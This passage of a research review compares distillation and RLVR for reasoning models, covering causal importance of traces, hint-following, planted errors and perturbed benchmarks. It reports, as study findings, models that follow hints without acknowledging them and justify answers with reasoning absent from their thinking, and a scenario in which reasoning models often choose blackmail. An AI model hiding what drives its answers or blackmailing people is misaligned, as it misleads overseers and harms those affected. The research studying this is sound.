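The three 32B models score within about three points of each other on both sets of questions. Adding RLVR to the distilled model lowered its score by two points on one set and raised it by a fraction of a point on the other, while going from 7 to 32 billion parameters changed scores by 11 or 12 points. Xiong and colleagues didn't test suggestibility, so their results don't contradict the one advantage that Fu and colleagues' RL-trained models clearly had. But the results do count against the broader claim that RLVR ties a model's conclusions more closely to its reasoning. So does *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), which found no general increase in the causal importance of the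 trace after RLVR.

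## Cutting, corrupting and hinting: how far answers depend on the written reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by Qinan Yu and four colleagues at Stanford University, gives the most direct evidence against the idea that RLVR ties answers to reasoning. The team applied GRPO to small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and compared the traces before and after. On about half of the puzzles, the answers depended less on the traces after GRPO. On eight puzzles where that dependence was close to zero, training first on 64 worked solutions from a teacher raised it severalfold. Fu and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about both training methods after applying GRPO to the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

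### Causal importance and sufficiency

Causal importance is the degree to which a model's answer depends on the trace it wrote. To measure it, the Stanford group cut a trace off after its first token, then after its second, and so on to the end. At each cut they made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had reached with the full trace. Call that probability $p_k$ after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ after all $T$ of them. Causal importance is then

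$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

A Bernoulli distribution has two outcomes, here "this answer" and "any other answer". The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) measures how different two distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from zero when they are identical to one when they have no outcome in common.

Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.1 until it has written 80% of the trace, and 0.9 from then on. The divergence is 0.53 at every cut in the first 80% and zero afterward, so the causal importance is 0.8 × 0.53, or 0.42. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token, the causal importance is zero. If the model finds the answer 20% of the way through and spends the rest of the trace checking it, the causal importance is only 0.11. Longer checking therefore lowers the measure, even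 though checking is part of reasoning.

Sufficiency is the degree to which the trace leads to an answer without help from the question. The Stanford group deleted the answer from the trace, leaving $t'$, and had a separate model (GPT-4o mini) follow the reasoning to a conclusion $\hat{y}$, once with the question $q$ and once without it. A trace scores 1 when the two conclusions agree and 0 when they differ, which a bracketed condition can express:

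$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\,\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q,t')\,\big]$$

This is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing or by restating the question. Using GPT-4.1 mini as the reader gave almost the same scores.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. Student A in the earlier example, which multiplies whenever it sees "each", would score well on both because its answer depends on the line "24 × 6", and a reader can finish the multiplication without seeing the question. Student B solves the problem internally and then writes out a correct explanation, so its explanation would be fully sufficient but have no causal importance.

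### RLVR on forty kinds of puzzle

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a set of programs that generate problems and check the answers. For each kind of puzzle, the Stanford group trained a separate copy of the model on 20,000 examples, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17, which suggests that training had no reliable effect rather than a harmful one. But after training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means that the model's answer was practically fixed before it wrote anything.

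Some of the traces had lost all content. A Llama model trained in the same way on futoshiki, a number puzzle with greater-than signs, ended up writing "reasoning process here", a phrase from its own instructions. On puzzles that require a series of operations on a matrix, the Qwen model began listing the operations without writing the intermediate matrices, even as its accuracy improved.

To test whether the traces improved accuracy, the group trained further copies to answer directly, without written reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote traces were about five points less accurate than those that answered directly, but on the other tasks they were 18 points more accurate. The measures therefore indicated fairly well which tasks the traces helped with.

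The control also makes low dependence on the written reasoning look less worrying. Mirroring a matrix only means moving each number to a new place, and a model that can do this without writing anything down isn't necessarily relying on a feature that merely correlates with the right answer. The Stanford group call the direct solutions shortcuts because they skip step-by-step execution, but these results don't show that the model relied on such a feature.

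RLVR did reliably raise both causal importance and sufficiency when accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Both also rose outside ReasoningGym, on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Tasks where the trace had little influence before training seldom gained much from it.

### Sixty-four traces from a teacher

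For the next experiment, the Stanford group chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. Before applying GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, which they had prompted to explain each solution as if to a student. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn a way of working rather than a set of solutions. The results below are approximate values at the end of GRPO.

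| Teacher traces before GRPO | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without teacher traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The run without traces covered the same eight tasks, so the difference probably isn't just the small chance improvement that tasks chosen for their low scores might show on a second run.

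The likely explanation, which the group offer as a hypothesis, is that GRPO can only reinforce what a model already writes. If none of the model's attempts lists the intermediate matrices, GRPO has no such attempt to reinforce. A few dozen examples make such attempts common enough for GRPO to reinforce them.

Every model in the table had RLVR, so the experiment compared RLVR with and without a little distillation beforehand, rather than distillation with RLVR. The traces also differed from those in DeepSeek's recipe because they were tidy explanations written on request, without the many false starts and second thoughts in a reasoning model's thinking.

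Like teacher traces, adding causal importance or sufficiency to the GRPO reward raised both measures, but accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. So making the answer depend more on the trace did not by itself make the model better at the puzzles, and the accuracy gain from o3-mini's traces probably came from their content.

One trace from a model rewarded for causal importance shows that an answer's dependence on the written reasoning does not make that reasoning sound. Asked how many 1s there are in the binary form of 102,202,527, which has 17, the model wrote a binary number containing eight 1s and then wrote that it had counted 16.

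### Why two studies of one model disagree

The two groups disagree little on the quantity they both measured, which is how far answers depend on the reasoning steps. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, GRPO did not increase that dependence either. It improved resistance to wrong suggestions, which the Stanford group didn't test. Both papers call their subject causal, which makes the results look more contradictory than they are.

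The choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest. Fu and colleagues trained one model on mathematical word problems and tested it on six kinds of task, most of them unlike its training. Each Stanford model was trained 20,000 times on a single kind of puzzle and tested on the same kind, which gave it an unusually good opportunity to learn to produce the answer directly. When the Stanford group used difficult mathematics instead, RLVR strengthened the connection between trace and answer. Both sets of results fit the view that RLVR strengthens this connection when the model needs written steps and lets it weaken when the model doesn't.

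The interventions also differ, because cutting a trace short removes information, whereas corrupting it adds false information that the model may follow or reject. If a model reaches its answer halfway through a trace and the last line is then replaced with a different number, the model might well copy that number. Fu and colleagues would record a strong effect, while the causal importance would be moderate at best. They also measure only changes in accuracy, so a cut that lowered the model's confidence without changing its answer would count only in the Stanford study.

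On distillation, the Stanford result agrees with Fu and colleagues' own figures, in which the distilled 32B model depended on its reasoning steps much more than DeepSeek-R1 did. The part of their argument that still holds is that the RL-trained models were better at resisting wrong suggestions.

### Rewarding a model for trusting a hint

Even that advantage depends on the training problems. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a model with one billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with hints. Each hint read "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number, which was right 75% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

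A model that always repeats the professor's number gets an average reward of 0.75, while one that does the arithmetic gets an average reward equal to its success rate. Following the hint therefore raises the reward of any model that would get fewer than three in four of these questions right by doing the arithmetic. GRPO strengthens this incentive because it compares attempts at the same question. If the model can't solve a question and the hint is wrong, every attempt fails and all the advantages are zero, so following the hint isn't penalized. If the hint is right, GRPO rewards exactly the attempts that followed it.

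Training went as expected from this arithmetic. Overall accuracy levelled off near 75%, and the model followed wrong hints more and more often. Its traces seldom mentioned the hint. To see what the answers depended on, Jia and colleagues changed the number in either the question or the trace and compared how much the model's answer probabilities shifted. As training continued, the number in the question came to affect the answer more than the number in the trace did.

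RLVR can thus teach a shortcut in the strict sense. The experiment was designed to produce one, and few real training sets include a professor's suggested answers that are right three times out of four. But it shows that a model's resistance to suggestions after RLVR reflects the problems it trained on. Fu and colleagues' word problems contained no useful hints, so training on them did not reward a model for using hints.

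Jia and colleagues ran a less contrived test and got a milder result. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on ordinary mathematics without hints, and injected wrong hints only when testing it. As training went on, the responses that followed a wrong hint became less likely to acknowledge it. They reversed this by letting only the trace tokens contribute directly to the parameter updates. This kept most hint-following visible in the trace without lowering accuracy on questions without hints, but it did not make the model follow wrong hints less often. None of these experiments included a distilled student, so they don't show whether imitation would have done better.

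### Hints given before the reasoning starts

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, including an expert's opinion and a supposedly leaked answer key. A companion paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines the 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of them, keywords related to the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the visible answer. In 32.4% they appeared in both, and in 11.8% in neither.

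DeepSeek-R1 accounts for 1,208 of those responses, about 40% of the hinted questions it answered. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, R1 lost an average of 0.7% of its correct answers after a wrong suggestion. The two studies used different questions and hints, and Young counts every answer that matches the hint, so the 1,208 include some that R1 would have gotten wrong anyway. Still, timing must explain much of the difference, because Fu and colleagues inserted the suggestion after R1 had finished its reasoning, while Young's hints were there from the start and could shape it. QwQ-32B, the other model that looked resistant in Fu and colleagues' test, gave the hinted wrong answer in about a third of its responses in Young's.

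In one case, R1 answered a medical question about diabetic patients and catheters. Its thinking contained an argument for the correct option, but it then chose the hinted one and justified it with a physiological mechanism that did not appear in its thinking.

The rates for individual models are weak evidence about distillation. The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, but the models differ in size, architecture and training. None is from DeepSeek's distilled series, and Young does not record which models learned from another model's traces. Keyword matching is also crude, because a thinking section can contain the word "pattern" or "source" without referring to a hint.

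Two studies gave hints to DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter student, which was built on Qwen. On graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer, Jia and colleagues found that the student acknowledged the hint's influence 54.3% of the time, compared with 89.4% for Qwen3-8B. This difference is not evidence for RLVR over distillation, because Alibaba also distilled its smaller Qwen3 models, with an on-policy stage.

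Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Thought Branches* that a model's answer can depend on its trace even when the trace doesn't mention the hint that influenced it. They collected 40 traces in which the same 14B student gave a hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, supplied the first few sentences of the trace, and let the model finish 100 times. The more of the trace they supplied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider (the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces). So the written reasoning carried the hint's influence to the answer rather than being an explanation added afterward, but a reader of the trace would not have known where that influence came from.

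### Planted errors on easy and hard tasks

How much a trace matters also depends on the task's difficulty. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step of a model's reasoning on problems it had solved, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MMLU tests knowledge in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a mix of difficult reasoning tasks.

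| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors did more damage on tasks where the model was already less accurate. The same held within MMLU, where Gemma ended up wrong 7.5% of the time on high-school psychology and 53.7% on obscure global facts. The BBH figures are probably too high, because human annotators found that the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's BBH continuations, the annotators judged 24% to be wrong, compared with 44% under automatic scoring. That is still above the 15% they found for MMLU.

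Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation they could explain to difficulty and less than 1% to the kind of error. That seems too simple, because the kind of error clearly matters when it damages the calculation. On BBH's multi-step arithmetic, changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while a false verbal statement did so only 18.6% of the time.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only one of the three models distilled from a reasoning model, was the least affected overall. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they believe gave it a habit of checking its work. But DeepSeek trained its students with SFT alone, so if the model has this habit, it learned it by imitating R1. The experiment can't establish that it does, because Jia and Mu planted the errors in the steps after the thinking section and left the thinking itself intact. The model could have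 taken the right answer from that section, which the other two models didn't have.

Differences in difficulty complicate every comparison between a student and its base model. If distillation makes a benchmark easier for the student, that alone may make the student's answers depend less on its trace.

### Models that repair their traces

A model can also score low on dependence because it notices a corrupted step and fixes it. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on problems from mathematics competitions and a general reasoning benchmark. They corrupted the models' reasoning in three ways, including by inserting the word "not" at random. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost substantial accuracy under all three corruptions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost much less, and almost none when "not" was inserted.

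The distilled model would score worse on a measure of trace dependence for disregarding a stray "not", although a careful reader should do the same. The distilled models that von Recum and colleagues tested also recovered from planted errors.

It is less certain how much of the robustness comes from distillation. Zhao and colleagues describe the student as a distilled version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but DeepSeek started from a base model already specialised in mathematics, so the comparison also includes the effect of that extra training. The rechecking behind the robustness may also be indiscriminate. Zhao and colleagues had another model classify the places where R1 itself went back over its work, and it judged that the great majority served no purpose. They suggest that reasoning models learn to reconsider often rather than at the right moments, which would fit reports that students improve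 even when the traces they learn from contain mistakes.

Models repair a planted error more easily when it looks out of place. Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario where reasoning models often decide to blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the trace barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. These were decisions rather than mathematics problems, but the same caution should apply to any study that plants text the model would never have written, because a small effect may reflect a clumsy edit. Cutting a trace short avoids part of the problem because the remaining text is the model's own, although forcing an answer mid-thought is also unnatural.

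### Reasoning that a model does not write down

The remaining explanation for low dependence is that the model reasons internally, as the Stanford models seem to have done on the matrix puzzles. A more capable base model may be able to do more of this, so a student built on it might need its trace less, regardless of how developers then trained it. A fair comparison of distillation and RLVR therefore has to use the same base model for both.

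In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted Qwen3-1.7B 50 times from each step of its solutions to mathematics problems and counted how often it reached the right answer. The chance of success was better than even at every step in 24% of responses with thinking mode off, and in 61% with it on. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more of the problems before the response begins.

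But each restart let the model write out the rest of its reasoning, so a good chance of success at the first step shows only that the model will probably reason its way to the answer. The Stanford method, which makes the model answer immediately, is a better test of whether it already has the answer at that point.

Internal reasoning can also be poor. Students B and C in the earlier example both ignore their traces, and rewording the question is the only way to tell which one relies on a shortcut.

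## Changing the problem: irrelevant facts, new numbers and rewritten questions

Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation's gains are "largely driven by spurious correlations". They tested models on mathematics problems with useless numbers added, and a model distilled on DeepSeek-R1's traces lost a larger share of its correct answers than a copy of the same base model trained with GRPO. This result favours RLVR, but it doesn't show that spurious correlations account for most of distillation's gains. A different test on larger models found that those with and without reinforcement learning were about equally unstable.

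### What each kind of change can detect

These tests change a problem that a model can solve and check whether the model still gets it right. The meaning of a failure depends on the change. In the earlier example, 6 boxes hold 4 pens each, and the answer is 24. The table below shows how three hypothetical models would answer three altered versions. The first has memorised that the answer to the boxes question is 24. The second multiplies all the numbers whenever a problem contains "each", much like Student A. The third works out the relation between boxes and pens.

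| Altered question | Memorised answer | Multiplies at "each" | Works out the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight boxes hold 7 pens each. How many pens are there? | 24 (wrong) | 56 | 56 |
| Six boxes hold 4 pens each. Each box weighs 3 kg. How many pens are there? | 24 | 72 (wrong) | 24 |
| 24 pens fill 6 boxes, with the same number in each. How many pens are in each box? | 24 (wrong) | 144 (wrong) | 4 |

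New numbers expose only the memorised answer, and the irrelevant weight exposes only the multiplying habit. The third question exposes both, but it requires division, so a model with no shortcut might still fail because it is bad at division.

Changing only the numbers can still make a problem harder. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that when a model fails after the numbers change, it is unclear whether its method or its arithmetic went wrong.

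### Adding irrelevant facts

The irrelevant-fact test is older than large reasoning models. In 2023 Shi and colleagues added irrelevant context to grade-school word problems. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, which generates new versions of such problems from templates, together with GSM-NoOp, which adds statements that have no bearing on the answer. (A "no-op" in programming is an instruction that does nothing.)

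Fu and colleagues applied the GSM-NoOp idea to the MATH-500 benchmark by having GPT-4.1-mini add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem. They called the result MATH500-Noop. In one original problem, f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and the task is to find f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The altered version adds "and given that a = 7 and b = −5". Neither letter appears anywhere else in the problem, so the answer is still 14/3.

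They measure how much a model relies on irrelevant features by its relative drop, which is the share of its accuracy that it loses. They calculate this in the same way as the relative effects behind their causal graphs. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% has a relative drop of 15/60, or 25%.

The clearest result is for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model whose causal graphs Fu and colleagues had compared before and after GRPO. Before GRPO, its accuracy was 39% lower on the altered problems than on the originals, in relative terms. After 2,000 steps, it was about 17% lower. Unless its accuracy on the original problems fell, the trained model solved at least a third more of the altered ones (0.83/0.61 is 1.36). Although the training problems resembled MATH-500, this is good evidence that RLVR can make a small model less distractible.

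Fu and colleagues also link this result to their causal graphs. Across the saved versions of two GRPO runs, they correlate the change in the number of ideal graphs with the change in the relative drop. The correlation is −0.68 (p = 0.065), and they call the trend "robust evidence" that the two are tightly linked.

The evidence is weaker than that. A coefficient of this size has a p-value of 0.065 with eight data points, but there were only six trained checkpoints. The other two points must be the starting models, for which both changes are zero by definition. With six points, the p-value would be about 0.14. Checkpoints from a single run are also not independent, and the number of ideal graphs is a noisy measure.

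### Distillation against GRPO on one base model

Fu and colleagues compared the two training methods on Qwen2.5-3B, using OpenR1-Math-220k, a public set of mathematics problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1. They distilled one copy of the model on the traces and trained another with GRPO on the same problems. The distilled copy did better than the GRPO copy on MATH-500 but worse on MATH500-Noop.

This design compares like with like, which most of the literature does not do, and the results favour GRPO. But whether distillation's gains are "largely" spurious depends on how much of the gain remains on the altered problems, and measuring that requires a comparison with the base model. The invented figures below show why.

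| Invented model | Original problems | With irrelevant facts | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 28% | 30% |
| After RLVR | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| After distillation, case 1 | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| After distillation, case 2 | 60% | 42% | 30% |

In case 1, the distilled model's relative drop is two and a half times the RLVR model's, but its accuracy on the altered problems is 15 percentage points higher. This makes it the better choice for solving problems that contain irrelevant facts. Relative drop is therefore a poor way to rank models whose accuracy differs.

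Case 2 has the pattern that Fu and colleagues report: the distilled model scores higher than the GRPO model on the original problems and lower on the altered ones. But distillation raised the base model's score by 20 points on the originals and 14 points on the altered problems, so 70% of the gain carried over. The distilled model's relative drop is the same as the base model's, so by this measure distillation left the reliance on irrelevant features unchanged. The gains would be largely spurious only if less than half of the improvement carried over. Fu and colleagues tested the base model in their other experiment, but they base this conclusion only on the comparison with GRPO.

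Fu and colleagues also compare DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B student with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the same student after further training with GRPO. GRPO improved accuracy on both versions of the benchmark and narrowed the gap between them. A gap remained, and they suggest that the correlations a model picks up in distillation are partly irreversible.

But a gap can remain for other reasons. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had never trained on R1's traces, still had a relative drop of about 17% after 2,000 steps of GRPO. To attribute the remaining gap at 1.5 billion parameters to distillation, one would need to compare it with the gap in a model of the same size trained with GRPO but without distillation.

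Some of the altered problems may also be faulty, because an added condition can change the correct answer. The condition "a = 7" is harmless in the example above, but letters like a and b are common in mathematics problems. Suppose a problem states that a + b = 12 and asks for the largest possible value of ab, which is 36. If a language model adds "given that a = 7", then b must be 5 and the answer becomes 35. A model that answers 35 would be correct, but it would be marked wrong if the answer key were copied from the original problem. Fu and colleagues describe no check for such cases. Faulty items would affect both copies of the model, but perhaps not equally, because a copy that reads the added condition more carefully would lose more marks.

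A distilled student might also fail without relying on the irrelevant number. Students trained on R1's traces write long responses and often reconsider, so an unexplained "b = −5" could lead one to discuss at length what b is for. Fu and colleagues cut responses off at 24,000 tokens in their main experiments. If the same limit applied here, a student that reached it before settling on an answer would be marked wrong.

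Finally, the direct comparison covers one base model with 3 billion parameters and one training set. It is an open question whether the result holds at 32 billion parameters or with another family of models.

### Ten examples and a format

Even if distillation's gains are largely real, they could come from something other than new reasoning ability. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning on worked solutions mostly teaches small models the format of a step-by-step solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 20 passes over only ten examples, using solutions from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and then repeated the experiment with damaged examples. The average below covers five mathematics benchmarks.

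| Ten training examples | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.2 | 59.4 | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 81.2 | 84.2 | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 79.2 | 88.2 | 62.6 |
| Solutions with shuffled steps | 69.8 | 83.6 | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 64.4 | 80.1 | 51.6 |
| Steps mismatched with the solution | 48.4 | 67.6 | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 16.8 | 2.6 | 8.3 |

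Ten correct solutions raised the average by 26 points, to within three points of rStar-Math, a far more elaborate method for training small models. The choice of examples made little difference; five runs with different sets of ten averaged 81.0% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Making the answers wrong barely lowered the average.

The result is directly relevant to DeepSeek's 7B student, which started from the same base model. That student scored 92.8% on MATH-500, 38.6 points above the base score in the table, and ten examples were enough to gain 27 of those points. Around two-thirds of the improvement on this benchmark may therefore require almost no teaching, though the proportion is rough because the two groups used different test settings.

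Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the model imitates the structure of reasoning without acquiring the substance. The model does seem to imitate the structure, but it doesn't follow that the substance is missing. A model can't get four out of five of these problems right just by numbering its steps, because the final answer has to be correct. Ten examples are too few to teach that much mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to do most of it, and the examples got it to use that ability. Yang and colleagues didn't change the problems to test whether the ability itself relies on shortcuts.

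The content of the steps mattered as well as the format. When the layout was intact but the steps didn't match the solution, the average score fell by 17 points, and the MATH-500 score was lower than before any training. The base scores are also a concern, because the paper reports 21.6% for the base model on a college mathematics benchmark in one place and 37.5% in another.

The effect also depends heavily on the base model. The same ten examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six benchmarks from 24.1% to 46.9%. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9.9% to 10.2%, although its instruction-tuned version scores 37.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 3.6% to only 11.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-72B didn't improve, but Yang and colleagues used a lighter form of fine-tuning on models above 7 billion parameters, which may have limited the gain.

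A distillation study that uses only small Qwen models may thus fail to separate what the teacher taught from what the model could already do. RLVR studies have the same problem, since some Qwen models improve even when rewards are random.

Increasing the number of short solutions from two to ten per benchmark raised the average score from 62.4% to 65.3%, but larger sets, of up to 2,500 per benchmark, never averaged more than 64.2%. The teacher in that experiment was a small Qwen model, the same size as the student. With only ten examples, R1 was a worse teacher than the Qwen model, probably because its long traces are hard to imitate from so few. DeepSeek's far larger set of R1 samples took the student well beyond 81% on MATH-500, so the plateau is weak evidence about distillation from a strong reasoner at full scale.

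### Larger models and other changes

*OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of how to build training data for reasoning models, compares 32-billion-parameter models on variations of short puzzles called "Alice in Wonderland" problems. In a typical one, Alice has three brothers and two sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is three, because Alice is one of them. The variations change the problem but not the structure of the solution, so a model that has learned the method should do about equally well on all of them.

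Accuracy swung widely from one variation of a problem to the next. The swings were about as large for S1.1 and LIMO, which had only SFT, as for Light-R1 and QwQ-32B, which also had reinforcement learning. If RLVR generally replaced shortcuts with sound methods, Light-R1 and QwQ-32B should have been steadier.

This conflicts with what Fu and colleagues found, but the 32B models are about ten times larger, they come from different developers, and their problems had no irrelevant facts added. The models trained with reinforcement learning had SFT first, so the comparison doesn't include RLVR alone.

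*OpenThoughts* also reports that the 32B reasoning models did much better on these puzzles than earlier models trained at the largest scales. Distillation therefore improved performance on altered problems as well as on familiar benchmarks, though the results remained uneven.

For the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov and colleagues alter the text of AIME 2024 and 2025 problems with 13 reversible transformations that leave the mathematics unchanged. One reverses the letters of every word, so that "Six boxes hold 4 pens each" becomes "xiS sexob dloh 4 snep hcae". Others write the text along the edge of a rectangle, alternate the letters of two different problems, or insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives. For every transformation except "not not", the prompt explains the change, and the model has to undo it before solving the problem.

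Average accuracy fell by the following amounts. The three proprietary models date from early 2026.

| Model | Reasoning training | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Not disclosed in detail | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not disclosed in detail | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Distillation and reinforcement learning | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Not disclosed in detail | 52%, mainly refusals |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | Distillation | 53% |

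The table doesn't establish which training method is better. The distilled Nemotron model has a quarter of the Qwen model's parameters and scored only six points lower. On the two hardest kinds of scrambling, which break the text into single letters, the Qwen model and DeepSeek's distilled 70B student both scored zero.

Those zeros are also poor evidence of shortcuts in mathematics. Scrambling breaks up the tokens a model reads, so the model may never recover the problem it is supposed to solve. Nemotron-7B solved none of the rectangle problems, and its responses to them averaged 27,000 tokens, close to the 32,000-token limit beyond which a response counted as a failure.

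The transformations that leave the text readable are more informative about reasoning. They add double negations, swap words for their opposites and define the swaps, or wrap terms in meaningless labels. All the models, including the distilled ones, handled these changes relatively well. If distilled students depended on the familiar wording of competition problems, the changes should have hurt their performance badly.

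Other benchmarks include few models that bear on the question. *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) presents one such benchmark, Math-RoB. On a 40-question test, replacing digits with Greek letters lowered GPT-4o's score from 97.5% to 82.5%. The score of o1-mini, the reasoning model of the two, fell from 97.5% to 92.5%, or two fewer correct answers. Math-RoB includes no distilled model with an RL-trained counterpart.

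MATH-Perturb (2025) includes "hard" changes, which alter a problem so that its original method no longer works, as in the third question about pens. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers both MATH-Perturb and RoR-Bench, which similarly changes the conditions of elementary problems to see whether models recite the familiar solution. Yang and colleagues cite losses on MATH-Perturb of 16.5% for o1-mini and 12.9% for a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model. Neither model is a small student, so the losses show that a distilled model's failure on an altered problem need not come from distillation, since its teacher might fail too.

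A drop in score is also meaningful only if the model could solve the original problems. *Catch Me If You Can* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen3-0.6B as brittle when questions are changed, with the sharpest decline coming from irrelevant additions. But the model's exact-match score was 1.1% before the additions and 1.3% after them.

### Problems a model has already seen

MATH-500 and past AIME exams are public, and so are many solutions to them. A model may therefore have been trained on a test problem during pre-training, distillation or RLVR. Yu, Jing and colleagues consider this overlap a major reason benchmark scores are misleading.

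They test for it by deleting part of a question. In one problem, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(x) = x + 1, and the model must find g(f(5) − 1), which is 7. The shortened version leaves the brackets after g empty, so it has no definite answer. A model that still replies 7 has probably seen the original. Their "memory completion rate" is the share of cases in which a model fills in the missing information.

Overlap between training and test problems can distort a comparison of distillation and RLVR even when both methods train on the same problems, as they did in the Qwen2.5-3B experiment. If the training set included some MATH-500 problems or close variants, the distilled copy would have had more to memorise, because only it trained on written solutions.

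Suppose a distilled student can solve 60% of the problems by reasoning, with or without irrelevant facts, and has memorised solutions to another 10%. If an added fact stops it from recognising the memorised problems, its score falls from 70% to 60%. This relative drop of 14% could be mistaken for distraction, even though irrelevant facts don't affect the student's reasoning. The test can also miss real distraction. If the student still recognises a problem, it may recite the right answer even when the added fact would have misled it on an unfamiliar problem.

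Changing the numbers in both versions of each problem would separate the effect of memorised answers from that of the added fact, because a memorised answer would then be wrong in both versions. Newly written problems are better because they also rule out a memorised method. Each new AIME exam provides 30, though with so few, a single problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. MATH500-Noop does neither, because it keeps the original problems and numbers and only adds irrelevant facts.

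### Training on distractions

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Seirênes* that models trained with RLVR can still be fragile when a prompt contains superfluous information or misleading suggestions, because their training problems contained no such distractions. To address this, they have one model play two roles: an adversary that writes a plausible but misleading hint for a problem, and a reasoner that tries to solve the problem with and without the hint.

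The adversary's reward is the fall in the reasoner's success rate. If the reasoner solves a problem in seven out of eight attempts without the hint and three out of eight with it, the adversary earns 4/8, or 0.5. If the reasoner solves the problem only once in eight attempts without the hint, the adversary can earn at most 0.125, so it concentrates on problems the reasoner can solve without a hint. The reasoner gets the usual reward for correct answers.

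Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 7 to 10 points, depending on model size. Hints from the 4-billion-parameter version also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by 4 or 5 points, so small or distilled models aren't the only ones that can be distracted.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a misleading caption in the prompt made the models much less accurate. Adding captions and reasoning traces to the training data brought accuracy with a misleading caption close to normal. The models' resistance to planted wrong reasoning improved less, even though the training included examples of that too.

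Distillation could use the same remedy. A teacher that ignores irrelevant facts could write traces for problems that contain them, and a student trained on those traces would see many examples of ignoring a useless number. The comparison on Qwen2.5-3B used ordinary problems for both methods, so it measures how distractible each method leaves a model by default, not how robust a distilled student could become.

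## Changing the training traces: what students learn from wrong, rewritten or missing reasoning

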